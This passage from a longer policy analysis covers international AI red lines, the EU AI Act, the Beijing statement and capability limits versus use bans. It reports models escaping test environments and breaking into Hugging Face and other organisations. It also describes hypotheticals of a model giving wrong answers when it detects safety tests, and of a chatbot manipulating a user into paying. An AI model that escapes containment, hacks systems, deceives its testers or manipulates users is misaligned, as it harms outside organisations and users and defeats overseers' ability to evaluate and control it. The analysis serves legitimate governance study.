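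Karl von Wendt, whose earlier list of red lines Manheim had used as an example, answered that a murder does not make criminal law unnecessary. But police and courts enforce criminal law, and Manheim was objecting to red lines without such enforcement. The organisers' treaty would meet Manheim's objection if states agreed to it. Until then, publishing more examples could do some of the damage he describes.

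States may well not agree on red lines. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only after a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The campaign responds by citing past agreements between rival powers. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

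The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward precedent, because it had no verification mechanism and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Segerie acknowledged this and said it was why the petition asks for verification and enforcement. The organisers also mention the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which smaller countries concluded without the great powers, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. An AI treaty without the United States and China would likewise leave out the countries where companies build the most capable models.

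The American government has objected to the whole approach. In a Security Council debate in the week of the launch, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected what Segerie's summary calls "centralized global governance" of AI. Segerie replied that this did not rule out all international norms, since Trump had promised the General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. That promise gives little reason for hope, because Trump was offering to use AI to check on biological weapons, which commits no one to inspections of AI.

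The administration has also resisted specific restrictions. The organisers note that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. They present this as a sign of momentum, and it does show that a company can keep its restrictions under pressure. It also shows that the American government did not want to be bound by restrictions similar to two of the campaign's example red lines.

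Others worry that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI already harms. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this argument in March 2023 against an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They wanted regulators to focus on exploited workers, discrimination and the concentration of power in a few companies. No prominent critic seems to have made the same argument against the Global Call.

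The launch announcement answers this criticism poorly. It describes recent cases of delusion and suicide linked to AI as "only early glimpses of far greater dangers", which presents them mainly as a warning of worse to come. The site's examples answer it better, because surveillance, impersonation and the abuse of children are all happening now. Kate Crawford, who is known for her work on AI's existing social and environmental harms, signed the Call. But the ten examples do not include discrimination or labour conditions, which were the main concerns of the 2023 critics.

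### What governments had done by December 2026

By Segerie's count, almost every country in that first Security Council debate favoured some red line. The statements he quotes from China and France both concern weapons that kill without human control, which diplomats had discussed for years before the Call. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding treaty on such weapons by 2026.

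The campaign had hoped that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, would produce a document defining clear and verifiable lines. It was the first time that all UN members had met specifically to discuss governing AI, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Brookings, the American think tank, was less hopeful about that season's diplomacy in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November Guterres was still urging countries to use the Dialogue to agree on "common baselines" for the most advanced systems, so the Geneva meeting had evidently not settled them.

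A group of national leaders went further in September with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement initiated by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The Finnish announcement of 21 September, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries as supporters, but *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government's version a day later had 21 countries plus the European Commission.

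The leaders want AI companies to test models before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess them. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

That last proposal comes close to a red line, but crossing the threshold would lead to a meeting rather than a ban, and the leaders did not say where any threshold should be. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

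The White House preferred promises from industry. At the end of September, AI executives signed an accord there to "self-police" their development of the technology. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding". Regulators cannot fine a company for breaking it, although the company risks its reputation.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. These are parts of a safety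 regime rather than a list of prohibitions, and his deadline falls almost eleven months after the campaign's. The next day he told the Security Council that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and called again for negotiations to begin on an autonomous weapons treaty, which a year earlier he had wanted finished by then.

The talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping mattered most because their countries are home to the leading developers. Fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of their September agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That summit led to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for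 "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying that both leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), did not find the commitment in any written statement from the talks. If the commitment holds, it would be a use prohibition and the closest thing to a new red line since the Call. Without a written text, however, it is unclear whether a commander who approves a hundred targets an hour would count as taking part in the decision.

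None of these steps sets a red line in the campaign's sense, which is a specific prohibition that states have agreed on internationally and can enforce. By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, neither of the organisers' more modest goals appeared close either. The General Assembly had not invited negotiations on AI red lines, and no group of ministers had opened any. *AI red lines*, a research agenda from November 2025, had already included among its open questions what to do if the plan failed.

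## What each list covers and what it leaves out

Article 5 and the Beijing statement have almost no subject in common, while the Global Call's examples include most of what is in both.

| Risk | Article 5 | Beijing statement | Global Call's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban, if the score leads to unjustified or out-of-context bad treatment | Nothing | Ban |
| Biometric surveillance | Bans on face scraping and on inferring sensitive traits; limits on live police use | Nothing | Ban on mass surveillance |
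| Manipulation | Ban, if significant harm results or is likely | Ban only on systems that can mislead their designers or regulators | Bans on manipulating whole populations or minors, and on posing as human |
| Child sexual abuse material | Ban, with a safeguards test for providers | Nothing | Ban |
| Weapons | Nothing | Ban on systems that substantially help to design weapons of mass destruction | Bans on systems that help to develop such weapons, on autonomous killing and on AI control of nuclear launch |
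| Cyberattacks | Nothing | Ban on systems able to carry out serious attacks alone | Ban on the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Nothing | Ban on systems able to copy themselves without human approval and assistance | Ban on systems able to copy themselves without human authorisation |

The Global Call has the most entries in the table but makes the weakest commitment, because its organisers offer these lines only as examples. The first column has gaps for weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, but other parts of the AI Act address them without banning anything.

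### Two meanings of deception

Manipulation is the only row in which Article 5 and the Beijing statement both have an entry, but they use the word for largely different things. Article 5 protects people whom a system deceives, while the Beijing line protects the people who check whether a system is dangerous. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the harm behind Article 5's first two bans as damage to individual autonomy and well-being, and points out that EU data protection and platform law already regulate much of the same conduct.

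Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely user that it will "die" unless she buys an upgrade, and she spends her rent money on it. This probably breaches Article 5, but it doesn't cross the Beijing line, because the designers may know exactly what their product does. Suppose instead that a model gives wrong answers about virology whenever it detects a safety test. If it can consistently mislead its testers, it crosses the Beijing line, even though no customer has lost anything.

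A lawyer might argue that Article 5 also covers the second case. A safety tester is also a person, and if she approves a release because of false answers, she has made a decision she would not otherwise have made, and that decision could seriously harm others. The wording of the ban seems to allow this reading, but most such tests take place before release, when the Act generally does not apply.

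The Global Call's example on impersonation covers a system that hides the fact that it is a machine, whether or not the user is harmed. The AI Act handles this mainly through a duty to disclose rather than through Article 5.

### Prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions

Other governments' prohibitions also mostly apply to uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) draws on a search of the original texts of laws, official guidance, strategies and bills that twenty jurisdictions had published by 30 July 2026. Outside experts checked the results. The sample is limited to jurisdictions that matter in AI policy but have no developer of the most advanced models, so it excludes the United States and China. It includes the EU, and also counts France and Germany separately for their domestic rules.

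The researchers left out defence and national security, and therefore autonomous weapons. They also left out court rulings, most voluntary company commitments and laws that don't specifically concern general-purpose AI or its risks. That left 127 prohibitions, some of which are only recommendations or clauses in unpassed bills. Of the 127, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome.

About half of the use prohibitions (roughly 45) are binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions (about five of 24). About half of the use prohibitions also name some way to detect a breach, compared with two fifths of the capability prohibitions. Ten of the capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, which has only two binding provisions of any kind in the study.

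Enforcement is weak for all types. More than half of the 127 prohibitions do not mention detection, and most of the others rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself. Only about eight name an outside monitor. Absolute bans do worst, as 27 of the 39 name no detection mechanism. This is largely because they tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary policing. None of the 127 prohibitions takes effect at a specified level of capability, although advocates of international red lines have called for agreed thresholds.

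Schwab and colleagues also compared the prohibitions with the six risk areas that the Global Call's organisers reported from their workshops, and found that only 43% fit. The rest include eight database records from Article 5, covering practices such as face scraping, biometric categorisation and live facial recognition. These records don't correspond to the Act's eight original banned practices, some of which do fit the six areas. The researchers describe the eight records as part of the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample, so a treaty limited to the six areas would leave out much of the existing law.

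Caio Machado, one of the study's five authors, works at The Future Society, which co-leads the Global Call, and the Call's organiser, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, helped verify the study's data. These ties give little reason to doubt the finding about the six areas, because that finding is awkward for the campaign. The conclusion that negotiators would find hardly any national practice to build on for the most severe risks deserves more caution. The study found one prohibition on CBRN uplift and none on offensive cyber capabilities, but it excluded the two leading AI powers and all of defence. It also excluded ordinary criminal law, which in many countries already forbids making biological weapons and breaking into computers, with or without AI.

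### How the AI Act handles catastrophic risk

The AI Act covers most of the Beijing statement's subjects in Articles 51 to 55, which regulate general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act uses this term for large-scale harm the most capable models could cause, such as damage to public health or security that spreads through the many products built on one model. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

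Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists the risks lawmakers had in mind, including weapons development, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, loss of control, and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

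A recital creates no duties of its own, and this one describes self-replication as a risk that needs attention, not one to forbid. If a company discovers that its new model can copy itself to outside servers, the Beijing statement would bar the model's release, while the AI Act requires the company to study and reduce the risk but then allows release.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025 to help providers comply, comes closer to a red line. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks they judge unacceptable, but they set the criteria themselves. The Code is also voluntary, and the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to extend such codes to companies that had not signed.

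The Commission can go further and restrict a dangerous model's access to the EU market or order its withdrawal. It would decide this case by case, since no rule specifies in advance which abilities would lead to a ban. Fines under this part of the Act reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion for mishandling the risk of a pandemic, compared with up to €3.5 billion for illegal social scoring.

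The exclusions for military use and for research before release apply to these duties as well as to Article 5. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the military exclusion covers only systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An AI system that controls nuclear missiles is therefore outside the Act, but the Act still applies to civilian use of a chatbot that soldiers also use. The Beijing statement contains no military exemption, and two of the Global Call's examples are aimed directly at armed forces.

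The AI Act's research exclusion covers "any research, testing or development activity" before release, except tests in real-world conditions. A separate exclusion covers systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. The Beijing statement has no research exclusion, so its ban on systems that can copy themselves would also apply inside a laboratory.

Exports are another gap. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. This is hard to defend for a ban that rests on human dignity.

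### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They then used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

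Article 5 does not forbid the attacks on computers described in the reports. The models did not score, categorise or sexually exploit anyone, and hacking a server does not distort a person's decisions. An agent that tricked an employee into revealing a password might come closer to breaking the ban on manipulation, but the reports do not describe such a case.

**The Beijing statement** probably forbids it. Its line on cyberattacks covers systems able to cause serious losses on their own, so it doesn't matter whether these attacks caused such losses. A model that can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a major platform without human help very likely has that ability, though the signatories never said how large a loss counts as serious. The line on deception is less relevant because Anthropic's September assessment found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents the company had disclosed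 by then.

**The Global Call's examples** are harder to apply. The one on cyberattacks covers the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. "Release" normally means a decision by the developer, so the example may not cover a model that escapes. Finding a single unknown flaw also doesn't show that a model finds such flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The World Economic Forum proposes a simpler rule that AI systems must not break into computer systems at all. That would cover both companies' models without any argument about losses or infrastructure, but it would need an exception for tests that a system's owner has agreed to.

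The EU has responded through the rules on systemic risk. In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports that the office asked because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month, though Faisal notes that the decision might slip into January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

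Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, and that some argue the research exemption covers the tests. They have a good case under the Act's text if the models were not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world tests, and the models attacked real companies, but an accidental escape fits the Act's definition of such a test poorly. The Act defines it as trying a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory to gather data, and neither company meant to test its models on Hugging Face or anyone else.

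The Commission has better arguments. The exemption covers only activity before a model goes on the market, so it would not protect further tests of a model already on sale. It also requires that research comply with other EU law. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟拟就AI智能体逃逸事件正式调查Anthropic和OpenAI* (界面, 2026), the Commission plans to ask whether the attacks affected organisations in the EU, and this requirement may be one reason. If the exemption does apply, the Act's rules on catastrophic risk begin only after developers first discover what a model can do.

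### Capability limits or use bans

The main argument for limiting capabilities is that a regulator can require tests before a model reaches the public, but can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. Later enforcement is often enough for social scoring, because a court can order an agency to stop and to compensate the people it treated badly, but a fine would achieve very little after an engineered pandemic.

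Banning a use of AI also adds least where the act itself is already a serious crime. Another rule about AI will not deter someone who is prepared to make a nerve agent, but they gain nothing from a model that cannot help with the chemistry. A few large developers are also easier to supervise than millions of users, at least until a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.

However, capability tests are less reliable than this argument requires. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that what an AI system can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the software around it. A model might fail a hacking test in a plain chat window and pass it a month later with better tools.

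Testing can also miss rare successes. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of 100. If the attempts are independent, a tester who tries 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing only failures (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). After release, a thousand attempts by users would almost certainly produce at least one success. Outside evaluators often have only days with a model, according to Schwab and colleagues, which makes such misses more likely.

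Supporters of capability limits reply that the burden of proof should lie with the developer, as in the Beijing statement. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* compares AI with nuclear power, where operators must show that a serious failure is extremely unlikely before they can start a reactor, even if nobody yet knows how to build one that safe. This is a fair answer if a model poses a real chance of catastrophe, but it is much less persuasive if the model's dangerous ability is speculative and its benefits are clear.

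In the 2026 break-ins, the tests themselves caused harm, which weakens the claim that testing comes before harm. These weren't isolated cases. Across ten evaluation runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Any serious limit on capabilities would therefore have to regulate how developers conduct tests, which the AI Act largely exempts.

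Use bans are easier to write and to apply. An inspector can check whether a school runs emotion-recognition software on its pupils without measuring everything else the software could do. National authorities already supervise employers, banks and police forces, so they don't need new ways to evaluate AI. The advantage is smaller for less clear-cut bans. The Bundesnetzagentur stresses that Article 5 requires assessing each case separately, and proving that a chatbot manipulated someone into a harmful decision could take years.

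Banning AI systems for what they are capable of makes no sense for some harms. A government can run a social scoring scheme with a spreadsheet, so banning every system capable of social scoring would ban most office software. A capability limit does make sense for help with biological weapons, because few people need the most dangerous knowledge and one successful attack could kill millions.

Neither a new ban on use nor a complete ban on the capability looks adequate for cyberattacks, because criminal law already forbids hacking and defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. The delayed release that the IDAIS scientists proposed in London seems more promising, because defenders could use the model to repair their systems first. The developer would still have to keep the model contained in the meantime, which OpenAI failed to do in July.
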